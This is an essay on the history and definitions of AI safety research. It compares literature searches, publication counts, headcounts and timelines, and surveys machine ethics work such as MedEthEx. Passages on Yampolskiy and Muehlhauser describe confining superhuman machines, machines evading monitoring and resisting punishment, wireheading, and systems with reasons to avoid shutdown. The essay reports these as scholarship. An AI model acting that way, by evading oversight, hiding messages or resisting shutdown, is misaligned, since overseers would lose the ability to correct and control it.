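In 2015 more than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The accompanying list of topics appeared in *AI Magazine* that year and online as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Their short-term priorities include unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons and privacy. They also include four technical topics:

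- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not behave badly anyway;
- security against manipulation;
- human control over a system once it is running.

The long-term priorities cover the same four technical topics, but for much more capable systems, including ones that modify themselves or have reasons to avoid being shut down.

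This supports part of Krueger's account. The list is broad and puts ethics on the short-term side, which Krueger says was common when people divided safety into "short-term" and "long-term". (Krueger dislikes those labels because they assume existential risk is far away.) But Russell and colleagues promoted the phrase "robust and beneficial", not "AI safety".

The list was also likely to be broad, whatever its organisers wanted, because so many people contributed to it. Russell and colleagues presented their work as a continuation of earlier projects, including a 2008–09 panel on the future of AI, and people who attended a 2015 conference contributed to the draft. Still, the organisers' protest that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI" shows that they were aware of their reputation.

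The other document, Krueger's example, is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but said they were discussing a different class of problem. They also mentioned that people in public discussions often called reducing accident risk "AI safety", so they were using an existing name, and they did not claim to be expanding it.

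Amodei and colleagues' remarks about superintelligence come closer to what Krueger describes. They wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios can lead to speculative discussions that lack precision, as critics had complained. In the interview, Critch suggested reading the paper while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous, and said that it "reads perfectly" that way. However, Amodei and colleagues' stated reason for avoiding extreme scenarios was to do productive research, which they expected to help with long-term risks as well.

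The acknowledgements in *Concrete Problems* show how close these circles were. They thank Krueger for detailed feedback and note that a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano, a co-author. Krueger was well placed to hear why people chose their words, which makes the account more credible. Still, its most important claim, that people broadened "AI safety" to gain legitimacy, rests on the recollections of Krueger and Critch. The documents confirm that the subject became broader in print and that Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid seeming speculative.

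### What *Concrete Problems* included

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite *Concrete Problems* as an example of the Safety Conception, but the paper's subject is considerably narrower than that conception. *Concrete Problems* lists fairness, privacy, security, transparency and misuse as related problems near the end.

In the same part of the paper, Amodei and colleagues named several other communities. One studies the safety of systems that interact with the physical world, and had formally verified the US federal system for preventing aircraft collisions. They noted that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning. Another is the "futurist community", including MIRI, whose work they described as more philosophical than their own. In 2016, then, they treated theorists of superintelligence as a related community, separate from their own, although later accounts of the field,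 such as Roytburg and Miller's, begin with those theorists.

A 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues emphasised long-term and extreme risks, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini use it as evidence for the Catastrophic Conception. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes the same survey as broader than *Concrete Problems* because it added monitoring and the wider setting in which people use a system, including cyberattacks. Both descriptions are fair, since the survey gave priority to a narrower range of harms but included more kinds of work on them.

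### How a broader name takes in older work

A 1994 paper by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni shows how older work can later be counted as part of a field. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was "some credible means of making them safe", and proposed formalising the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that robots must not harm humans, mainly for programs that plan sequences of actions.

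In 2015 Russell and colleagues quoted the warning in support of research on robust AI. A year later Amodei and colleagues listed the paper, which is older than the name "AI safety", under "Other Calls for Work on Safety" in a section on work related to the field.

Amodei and colleagues had promised only a few problems that were ready for experiments in *Concrete Problems*, but other writers then gave the paper a broader role. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* called it the landmark paper, and Critch and Krueger included it in their list of AI safety research agendas. They also listed the article by Russell and colleagues, who had not chosen that label for it. Once people read *Concrete Problems* as an overview of AI safety, its section on related work looks like the field's early history. Anyone who then applies the Safety Conception will count Weld and Etzioni as AI safety researchers,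 because their 1994 paper aimed to prevent harm from AI.

Later accounts can count too much earlier work as AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original paper as a survey and classification of 170 papers. That is roughly the number of entries in the original's whole bibliography, which includes open letters and a 1949 econometrics paper by Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin on estimating a single equation in a larger system. Amodei and colleagues cited the econometrics paper because econometricians had developed tools for working with partly specified models, which might help a system cope with unfamiliar data. Treating every citation in *Concrete Problems* as AI safety research would include Anderson and Rubin's paper, even though they were not trying to make AI safe and the term "artificial intelligence" did not yet exist.

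Applied literally, the definitions sort some of the older work as follows.

| Older work | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | Safety science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni on planning programs that avoid harm | Included | Excluded | Arguable | Included |
| Verification of the aircraft collision system | Included if the system counts as AI | Excluded | Included if the system counts as AI | Included |
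| MIRI's theoretical work on superintelligence | Included | Included | Mostly excluded | A later addition |
| Research on discrimination by machine learning systems | Mostly included | Mostly excluded | Included only if it uses safety engineering methods | A later addition |

A narrower name does not necessarily limit the field to technical work on dangerous AI. Critch and Krueger observed that people do not often consider fairness, accountability and transparency to be AI safety problems, because failures in these areas seldom directly threaten anyone's physical safety. But they argued that these issues could become matters of existential safety as AI gained more influence over society.

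In the November 2020 post, Critch scored ten existing research areas by how much they helped with existential safety, and called the scores "entirely subjective". Accountability and interpretability got 8 out of 10 and fairness got 6. Minimising side effects got 4 and robustness to changed conditions got 1, although both had been among the five main topics of *Concrete Problems*. Critch expected companies to work on robustness anyway, because they need it to sell products, and worried more about societies in which many people and many AI systems interact.

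By Critch's scores, fairness research belongs in a history of AI existential safety more than robustness research does. Burden's history, which also uses the term "AI existential safety", instead begins the formal work in the 2000s, with decision theory and Bayesian reasoning about intelligent agents.

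## How literature searches and timelines select the field's past

Nobody can check millions of papers against a definition by hand, so to describe a whole field, people have to turn the definition into a procedure. This might be a search string, a trained computer model, a list of organisations or a rule about what to include in a table. Details of the procedure, down to the choice of search words, settle much of what the definition left open.

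### From three word stems to 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research because they thought recent discussion had tied AI safety too closely to existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "AGI", and a match for "safe\*", "robust\*" or "align\*". The asterisk allows any ending, so "safe\*" also finds "safer" and "safety". The paper also needed a word connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. This condition cannot have excluded many papers, because "model", "data" and "system" all satisfied it.

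The search produced 2,666 papers after the researchers removed duplicates. That is strangely few, since tens of thousands of machine learning papers mention robustness. They may have narrowed the search in a way they did not describe. They added 117 papers by snowball sampling, which means starting from known papers and following citations, so the results depended on where they started. They chose 11 starting papers that they considered highly influential, including *Concrete Problems*, the research priorities of Russell and colleagues, and a survey of "machine unlearning" (making a model forget some of its training data).

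They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, or whose results applied only to one narrow use. They applied these rules first to titles and abstracts and later to full texts, which left 383 papers, about one in seven. The rule about motivation is the test of stated intention, and it matters most here because without it the review would have selected papers only by matching words.

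Software that maps which terms occur together sorted the vocabulary of these papers into four clusters. The largest concerned people and society, including trust and accountability. The others were safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and adversarial attacks and defences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight types of risk, building on a 2018 scheme from DeepMind's safety team. From the most papers to the fewest, these were:

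1. noise and outliers in data;
2. lack of monitoring, which includes models that nobody can interpret;
3. misspecified systems;
4. lack of control, which includes agents whose goals differ from people's preferences;
5. unsafe exploration;
6. adversarial attacks;
7. conditions that change over time;
8. undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and that its breadth challenges the field's association with existential risk. They said openly that they hoped this wider view would bring more participants, more funding and a more practical discussion.

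### What the word "robust" brought in

A search for "robust" will find research on robustness, but the word is much older than worries about AI. Statisticians call a method robust if a few bad data points cannot distort its results, whether or not errors could hurt anyone. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's examples of work on noise and outliers include a classification method of this kind, which discards suspicious observations. They also cite three papers on "safe semi-supervised learning", in which "safe" means that adding unlabelled examples will not make a model less accurate. They seem to have applied the rule about motivation generously, since they included such papers.

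Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Who Cares About Trust* that the terms "safety" and "robustness" were widely dispersed across AI research, and warned about using such generic words in searches.

Still, the search words do not fully explain the results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not search for "interpretable" or "explainable", yet the group that includes work on interpretability and explainability ranked second. They also found hundreds of papers that they judged to have a safety motive, most of which had nothing to do with extinction, and this would hold even if the groups ranked differently.

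The ranking is much less secure. One could test it by dropping "robust\*" from the search, or by adding "fair\*" and "explain\*", and seeing whether noise and outliers still came first. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post on papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, used a different procedure and found that interpretability was the largest area, followed by alignment training and then adversarial robustness.

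Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review captured the field on one day, missed most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and may have been biased by the keywords they added to papers themselves, though they thought this effect was minimal. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they describe as central to certain communities. People in those communities worry about existential risk, so a review of journals and conferences is bound to understate their share of the field. The review is therefore poor evidence about how much of AI safety concerns extinction, though it is good evidence that a lot of safety research concerns ordinary failures.

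### Topic queries

An older study shows how much the wording of a query can matter. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote separate queries for 11 areas and counted papers from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. This limits how many irrelevant papers are counted but does not measure how many relevant ones are missing. They left out verification because they could not find a query that returned few irrelevant results. A count of AI safety papers can therefore omit a subject because its vocabulary is too common.

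Their query for "AI ethics" matched "machine ethics", "friendly AI", or "existential risk" together with "AI". This grouped philosophers who wanted to build moral machines with MIRI and with Yampolskiy, who thought machine ethics was the wrong approach. The combined category grew steadily from 2003, but the chart cannot show which of these groups was growing.

Safe reinforcement learning was one of the low-volume topics in the same study, where the query for it required both "AI" and the exact phrase "safe exploration". In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, it was one of the four clusters. The field grew between the two studies, but the different queries alone could explain much of the difference.

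For interpretability, the search had the opposite problem of including too much. Juric and colleagues counted papers that combined "interpretable" with "artificial intelligence", and identified the topic as the main source of the field's growth. The journal with the most technical papers in their collection was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms". Probably few of the people who wrote these papers thought they were working on AI safety. Juric and colleagues warned that their queries might overestimate or underestimate the field, and that they had not read all the papers.

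### Citation clusters

Literature searches can use citations instead of keywords to find related papers, because researchers working on the same problem tend to cite each other even when they use different terms. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a CSET map that groups the world's research papers by their citations to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of receiving a fixed one.

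Toner and Acharya first found 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They read titles to narrow these to 13, then sampled papers from each and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% seemed relevant. Those eight held 15,197 papers, with about 6,200 in robustness clusters, 5,000 in interpretability and 4,000 in reward learning. They estimated that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research.

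This method can find papers that a keyword search would miss, but someone still has to choose the keywords and judge the clusters. Toner and Acharya acknowledged that reward learning was "a more awkward fit" because much of the work was meant to make robots more responsive to their users. Their relevance estimates were also rough. For one reward learning cluster, they gave 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

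They left a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI out of the total because most of it was not technical research in the three areas. That cluster included *Concrete Problems*, which other writers call the field's landmark paper, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so their count of AI safety research omits both.

### A definition turned into a computer model

The largest counts come from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). It counts research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with minimal adverse side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment and unwanted bias. It usually leaves out research agendas, polls of researchers, most work on privacy, and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. The side effects must be direct, so an article about AI gradually destabilising governments would not count.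 The definition is narrower in these respects than the Safety Conception, although ETO calls it "broad by design".

To apply it, CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, mostly using keywords, and kept those that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they picked out. The team used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a model on that set, and used the model to classify all the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection. Publication year was one of the clues the team considered. That may help with recent articles, but it makes the method risky for a historian, because a paper's age could count against it.

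ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 AI safety articles were published in 2017–2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates about 45,000 for 2018–2023, or 2% of AI research. ETO's *AI safety*, which has the current data, covers 2019–2024. It shows 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether.

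Comparing these editions can be misleading. In the previous one, 30% of articles had American authors, which would be about 13,500. The American number seems to have fallen, even though the new period replaces 2018 with 2024, when the field was much larger. This probably reflects a change in the records rather than a decline in American research, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations. ETO's *Documentation* also warns that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a particular article is AI safety research.

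Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an ETO count as evidence that AI safety research was scarce. The field looked small even though, as the article noted, the researchers had chosen a broad definition that included more than existential risk.

### Counting people instead of papers

Counting people gives a very different impression of the field's size. In a September 2025 forum post, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. He listed organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contributed significantly to it, and estimated the number of staff at each from its website.

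Only a small part of the gap between 1,100 people and 56,000 articles comes from comparing a workforce at one moment with six years of output. ETO's total averages more than 9,000 articles a year. If McAleese's 600 technical researchers had written them all, each would have had to write about 15 a year, with no two of them working on the same paper. Most of the articles must come from people McAleese did not count.

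The lists of organisations confirm this. None of ETO's three most prolific institutions, Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is on McAleese's lists. A robustness paper by a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon counts towards ETO's total but not McAleese's.

A commenter who worked on technical safety at a university made the same objection, saying that the post really counted people at AI safety organisations and missed researchers who did not use that label. McAleese agreed. The post also overcounted in places. It listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who worked there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It also listed Apart Research, a safety organisation, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

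The headcount also includes some people who don't work on catastrophes, since it covers the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for studying AI's present effects on society. Still, most of the organisations belong to the community that worries about advanced AI, so the figure is closer to a count of that community than of everyone trying to prevent harm from AI. A figure like McAleese's is the right kind to use for showing that few people work on catastrophic risk, and ETO's articles should not be cited against it as proof that the problem gets plenty of attention.

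### A timeline made by hand

Issa Rice wrote the first version of *Timeline of AI safety*, and Vipul Naik later expanded it considerably. They published their rules for including events. They tried to include the launch of every AI safety organisation, and they included most of the AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder. For the years before 2000, they tried to cover important fiction and scientific speculation "as comprehensively as possible". From 2000 onwards they were more selective, preferring commentary that was notable or had changed the conversation in particular communities.

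The timeline therefore begins with the Golem of Chełm, a creature that crushed its creator in a seventeenth-century story. *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* also have rows. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on making software agents safe has no row, perhaps because the rules for that period mention fiction and speculation but not technical research. Yampolskiy's 2011 talk is also missing, although his 2015 book has a row.

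The fuller coverage before 2000 also depends on what one community had already read. In several rows, Rice and Naik explain that a 2013 MIRI blog post listed the book as earlier work on the subject. In others, they cite a 2012 list of early ideas by Luke Muehlhauser, who later appears in the timeline as MIRI's executive director. In the row for a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, they note that a LessWrong writer had compared the article with Yudkowsky's thinking. For these rows, Rice and Naik were in effect using the citation test, with MIRI and its readers as the later field.

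The six disputed bodies of work fare very differently:

- **Machine ethics** has three rows: a 1987 article that introduced the term, a 2005 symposium and the 2008 book *Moral Machines*.
- **Safe reinforcement learning** appears only indirectly, through *Concrete Problems* in 2016 and a set of DeepMind test environments in 2017.
- **Adversarial robustness** first appears in 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave grants to three researchers. The discovery of 2013 has no row.
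- **Explainable AI, fairness research and RLHF** have no rows for their research, although there is one for ChatGPT.

Rice and Naik also published a list of what was still missing, including work on decision theory, *The Matrix*, and the change of name from "friendly AI". The list does not mention fairness or explainability, so they probably saw these as separate subjects rather than gaps to fill.

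A careless literature search could make the field look older than it is. A table in the timeline lists yearly Google Scholar mentions of several phrases, including 463 for "friendly artificial intelligence" in 1980, when Yudkowsky, who later coined the term, was a baby. The search presumably matched papers in which the three words appeared separately.

### Ten works and two procedures

The table uses ten works to show how much the two procedures can differ. It applies ETO's written definition to each work by hand, ignoring the dates ETO's data cover, and then checks whether the work has a row in the timeline. ETO's trained model might classify some of the works differently.

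| Work | ETO's definition | *Timeline of AI safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Waldrop's 1987 article introducing "machine ethics" | Out: calls for a new subject | In |
| Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on safe software agents | In | Out |
| Goodfellow and colleagues' 2015 paper explaining adversarial examples | In | Out |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Out: a research agenda | In |
| Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human preferences | In | Out |
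| DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017 | In | In |
| Grace and colleagues' 2017 poll on when AI will exceed human performance | Out: a poll of researchers | In |
| Kim and colleagues' 2018 method for interpreting neural networks | In | Out |
| Dwork and Feldman's 2018 paper on privacy-preserving prediction | Out: privacy research | Out |
| Mehrabi and colleagues' 2019 survey of bias and fairness | In | Out |

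The procedures agree on only two of the ten works, *Gridworlds* and the privacy paper. The works are deliberately varied, so this is not an estimate of how often the procedures would disagree in general. Where they disagree, ETO's definition favours technical results, while the timeline favours events that people talked about. Using only ETO's definition would produce a history of methods, while using only the timeline would produce a history of warnings, organisations and money.

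Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who use a third procedure, discuss six of the ten works as AI safety research, including the privacy paper that the other two procedures leave out. They also include Weld and Etzioni, but they cite a 2009 reprint, published fifteen years after the original, and wrongly list it with philosophical work on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

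## Machine ethics and roboethics

The name "machine ethics" comes from Mitchell Waldrop's magazine article *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), which *Timeline of AI safety* includes and ETO's definition leaves out. Waldrop began with the young Isaac Asimov, who was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators and instead imagined robots as machines designed by engineers. Waldrop described the three laws imprinted on these robots' brains as "engineering safeguards". He pointed out that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. He argued that people should therefore choose those values deliberately, which would take a theory and practice of machine ethics. The article thus treated ethics and engineering as one subject, whereas Yampolskiy later presented them as rivals.

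### From a name to a field

Few professional ethicists took an interest at the time. Machine ethics became an organised field only in the mid-2000s, largely through Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. In 2005 a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) brought researchers together for the first time to discuss how to build ethics into autonomous systems. The Andersons then edited the 2006 journal issue from which Yampolskiy took four of his references. In 2008 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book about building artificial moral agents. They and their colleagues distinguished top-down methods, which start from a moral theory, from bottom-up methods, in which a machine learns ethics from cases or experience.

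Thomas Powers asked whether a machine could apply Kant's test for a rule of conduct, which is whether the rule could hold for everyone. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed using formal logic to prove that a robot would take only permissible actions. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted household robots to search the web for ordinary people's opinions about an action before taking it, and called the idea a "safety valve".

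The philosopher James Moor devised the field's best-known classification, which he explained in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, such as a watch that helps its owner keep appointments. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually about safety or security. Moor's examples include cockpit alarms that warn of a collision and cash machines that limit withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethical features of many different situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can also do this, and it has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do.

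Moor wanted researchers to concentrate on explicit ethical agents. He thought that aiming for full ethical agents was too ambitious for now, and that stopping at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". In his scheme, a safety engineer who adds a cut-out switch to a machine is already building an implicit ethical agent.

### A program that advised on refused treatment

The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen also wrote programs. One, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the products for everyone affected and recommended the action with the highest total. But in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected utilitarianism because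 it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred a theory with several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. Such a theory has no rule for deciding which duty should prevail, so they had a program learn one from examples.

The result, MedEthEx, dealt with a single type of dilemma. A healthcare worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The method had four steps:

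1. The researchers scored both actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores for harm and good ran from −2 (a serious violation of the duty) to +2 (full satisfaction). On autonomy, trying again scored −1. Accepting the refusal scored +2 if the worker believed that the patient's decision was fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise.
2. They gave the program four cases along with the action that ethicists considered right. They also swapped the two actions in each case, to give it four examples of a wrong preference.
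3. The program started from the absurdly general rule that every action is better than every other. It added conditions until the rule fitted all the right preferences and none of the wrong ones.
4. When someone brought a new case, MedEthEx asked questions, converted the answers into scores, applied the rule and gave a recommendation with a justification.

Under the rule it learned, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit. In one training case, a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on harm, but the decision is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it. If the same patient refused because of an irrational fear, the worker should try again.

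The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the rule also gave the answer that the researchers considered correct in the 14 not used in training. They took those answers partly from a book on medical decisions and partly from the ethicist on their own team, which weakens the evidence. The result still shows that a program can extract a usable principle from very few judgments, at least where there are only three duties and two possible actions.

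The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, which reminded patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. EthEl then decided when to remind the patient and, if the patient ignored the reminder, when to alert the person in charge. Unlike MedEthEx, which only gave advice, EthEl acted on its own conclusions.

The first reason Anderson and colleagues gave for their work was to prevent harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines, so the work passes the test of stated intention and fits the Safety Conception. MedEthEx also learned from human judgments about which of two actions was better, which may remind readers of RLHF. Merton would probably have called MedEthEx an adumbration of RLHF, because it derived an explicit logical rule from a handful of agreed cases, whereas RLHF uses large numbers of comparisons to adjust a neural network.

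### Yampolskiy's objections

In the 2011 paper, Yampolskiy complained that most papers in this field were purely philosophical and did little more than argue about which moral theory to implement. He also argued that no theory could satisfy all of humanity, because ethical norms are not universal, and that even a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally, as people do.

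Yampolskiy wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding" instead. In support, he quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that if people and robots shared an acceptable law, people need not care much what the robots wanted. For very capable systems, Yampolskiy proposed confinement in sealed hardware, where people would ask only questions they could have answered without help. For example, a scientist with two equally promising possible cures for cancer, each taking three years to test, could ask the machine which to test first. A bad answer would waste three years, and the machine could not hide much of a message in a one-bit reply. His "grand challenge" was to design safety mechanisms that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times, ideally with each version able to prove its own safety.

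Yampolskiy's "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach" is much milder than its subtitle. He asked for scientific work to "supplement" the philosophy, and he wanted the experts who vetted questions for a confined machine to know the latest work in machine ethics. He also welcomed articles on roboethics and machine ethics in his conclusion, as preliminary work on "AI safety and ethics". Someone could therefore cite the paper either to exclude machine ethics from AI safety or to include it.

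Yampolskiy's alternative also changed quickly. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, an expanded version written with Fox, calls Hanson's reasoning about superhuman machines "incorrect" for minds unlike ours. It argues that a machine far more powerful than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment, so it would have no reason to obey the law. Such a machine could also get around simple limits on its behaviour, and confinement would only be a stopgap. The paper concludes that safety engineers should give machines goals that reflect the full range of human values and prove that the machines keep those goals as they improve.

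Joshua Fox was a research associate at the Singularity Institute, and the new proposal resembles the institute's plans for friendly AI. Yet the same article lists friendly AI as a variant of machine ethics. By then, the rejected and recommended approaches differed mostly in how powerful the machines would be and how much proof would be required.

Yampolskiy drew the line differently again in *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, a later interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, by then called MIRI. Yampolskiy said that machine ethicists were trying to build an artificial ethicist that would judge people, perhaps in "live or die" decisions. He argued that people could not take back moral oversight once they gave it up, or punish the machine for its mistakes, and that the result would be an "immortal dictator". A safety engineer, by contrast, would treat AI as a product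 and worry about liability. For example, a drone might find possible targets by itself but leave the decision to fire to a person.

### How well the objections hold up

Yampolskiy may have been right that most work in machine ethics was philosophy, although he gave no count. He cited a 2007 overview by the Andersons that described MedEthEx, EthEl and several programs by other groups. It also covered a proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues for proofs about robot behaviour, which is close to what Yampolskiy said was needed. He did not mention any of these as exceptions.

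The Andersons had also anticipated the problem of moral disagreement. They chose medicine because experts agree more often there than in other fields, and they wanted an advisory program to leave disputed decisions to its user. This approach works for a program with a narrow job, but not for a system whose decisions affect a whole society. Yampolskiy's first alternative has a similar weakness because people also disagree about laws, so someone would still have to decide which laws a law-abiding machine should obey.

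Yampolskiy's point about imperfect human morality came from within machine ethics. He credited it to Allen and two colleagues, who had made it when discussing a "moral Turing test", which compares a machine's conduct with a person's. The Andersons' solution was to compare the machine's conduct with what a trained ethicist would recommend. The objection therefore counts against one way of testing ethical machines, not against building them.

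The fear of a dictator applies best to full ethical agents, which Moor had advised researchers not to aim for. Moor also distinguished whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether people should let it, and noted that people could repair or reprogram a robot that went wrong. Still, Yampolskiy's concern had a basis in Moor's work. Moor suggested that robots might distribute disaster aid more fairly than officials had after Hurricane Katrina, and accepted that they would have to decide whom to help first, which is a live-or-die decision.

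Muehlhauser replied that the two approaches were complementary. Safety engineering might be enough for limited systems, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would need to want what people want. Yampolskiy accepted that safety engineering could not control such a machine, but thought nothing else could either. He argued that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that nobody could verify that a smarter, self-modifying system would keep to them. He concluded that people should never build fully autonomous machines, although he expected them to do so anyway. His position is coherent, but it makes machine ethics hopeless only for the most advanced systems, so it is no reason to think that MedEthEx was a mistake.

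### Nine problems that machine ethics had supposedly missed

Muehlhauser had already separated machine ethics from work on existential risk in his 2012 online history of concern about AI risk. He described machine ethics as research on less powerful machines, and wrote that safety from existential risk had been left to futurists on internet mailing lists. He listed nine problems that Yudkowsky had discussed in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and that "mainstream" machine ethics had mostly left untouched.

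Some of these problems appear in the machine ethics literature. J. Storrs Hall, whom Muehlhauser himself counted as a machine ethicist, wrote about self-improving AI. Guarini argued in 2006 that an artificial agent must be able to question and revise its initial instructions, because otherwise its designer would have to be perfect. Yudkowsky had much the same worry and proposed that a machine treat its goals as possibly mistaken.

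| Problem on Muehlhauser's list | What it means | Treatment in machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Radically self-improving AI | A system redesigns itself to become much more capable | Hall discussed it |
| AI as an existential risk | AI could end humanity or its control of the future | The Andersons mentioned such fears briefly |
| Hard takeoff | AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly | Absent from the overviews by Moor and the Andersons |
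| Interplay of goal content, acquisition and structure | Which goals a system has, how it gets them and how they fit together | Central to the field, though for simpler systems |
| Wireheading | A system tampers with its own reward signal | Absent from the same overviews |
| Subgoal stomp | A means to a goal takes the place of the goal | Absent from the same overviews |
| External reference semantics | A system treats its stated goals as an imperfect description of the right ones | Guarini raised a similar issue |
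| Causal validity semantics | A system allows for its makers' mistakes in giving it its goals | Guarini raised a similar issue |
| Selective support | People speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones | The Andersons preferred adding ethics to AI over stopping research, which is only loosely related |

The list is fairly accurate about what most machine ethicists were not thinking about, especially the behaviour of machines far more capable than people. The words "mostly" and "mainstream" allow for exceptions such as Hall. The list is less accurate about goals, since the field had spent years on where a machine's principles should come from and how to settle conflicts between them. Yudkowsky also invented the names of several items, so a search for those names would miss similar ideas under other names.

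Muehlhauser took all nine items from Yudkowsky's side, so machine ethics could at best have matched that side. A list taken from the Andersons' work might include ranking conflicting duties, justifying a decision to the person it affects, and checking a program against expert judgment.

The history was not simply partisan, as Muehlhauser criticised *Creating Friendly AI* for inventing terms and citing hardly any relevant work. He named dozens of publications it could have cited, including Waldrop's article and the paper by Weld and Etzioni, and added that Yudkowsky was still saying in 2006 that there were no major works to cite. The Andersons' 2007 overview in turn cited neither Yudkowsky nor I. J. Good, and Muehlhauser called this mutual neglect a communication gap.

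He also apologised for covering Yudkowsky in more detail than Hanson or Bostrom, and explained that he worked with Yudkowsky. His apology did not cover the comparison with machine ethics, where the same connection could have affected which problems he thought to list.

### The institute's own machine ethics

The same year, Muehlhauser counted his institute's research as part of machine ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, set out to find "a machine ethics suitable for navigating an intelligence explosion". They asked readers to imagine a genie that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, literally, permanently and throughout the universe. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. Told to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. Told to satisfy people's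 desires, it may find it easiest to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm applied the same reasoning to the methods of machine ethicists. They argued that a powerful machine would treat rules outside its goals, of the kind Hanson and Powers had discussed, as obstacles to remove. Rules inside its goals would need exact definitions of words like "harm", which nobody has. A machine that learned from cases, as Guarini's did, might generalise from a coincidence in its examples or encounter situations unlike any of them. They recommended giving the machine the values that people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to work these out or whether different people's values would converge.

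They did not test the Andersons' theory of several duties, which they listed among the theories they had no space to consider. Their test would suit MedEthEx poorly anyway, because it assumes a machine with unlimited power, and MedEthEx could only advise a healthcare worker.

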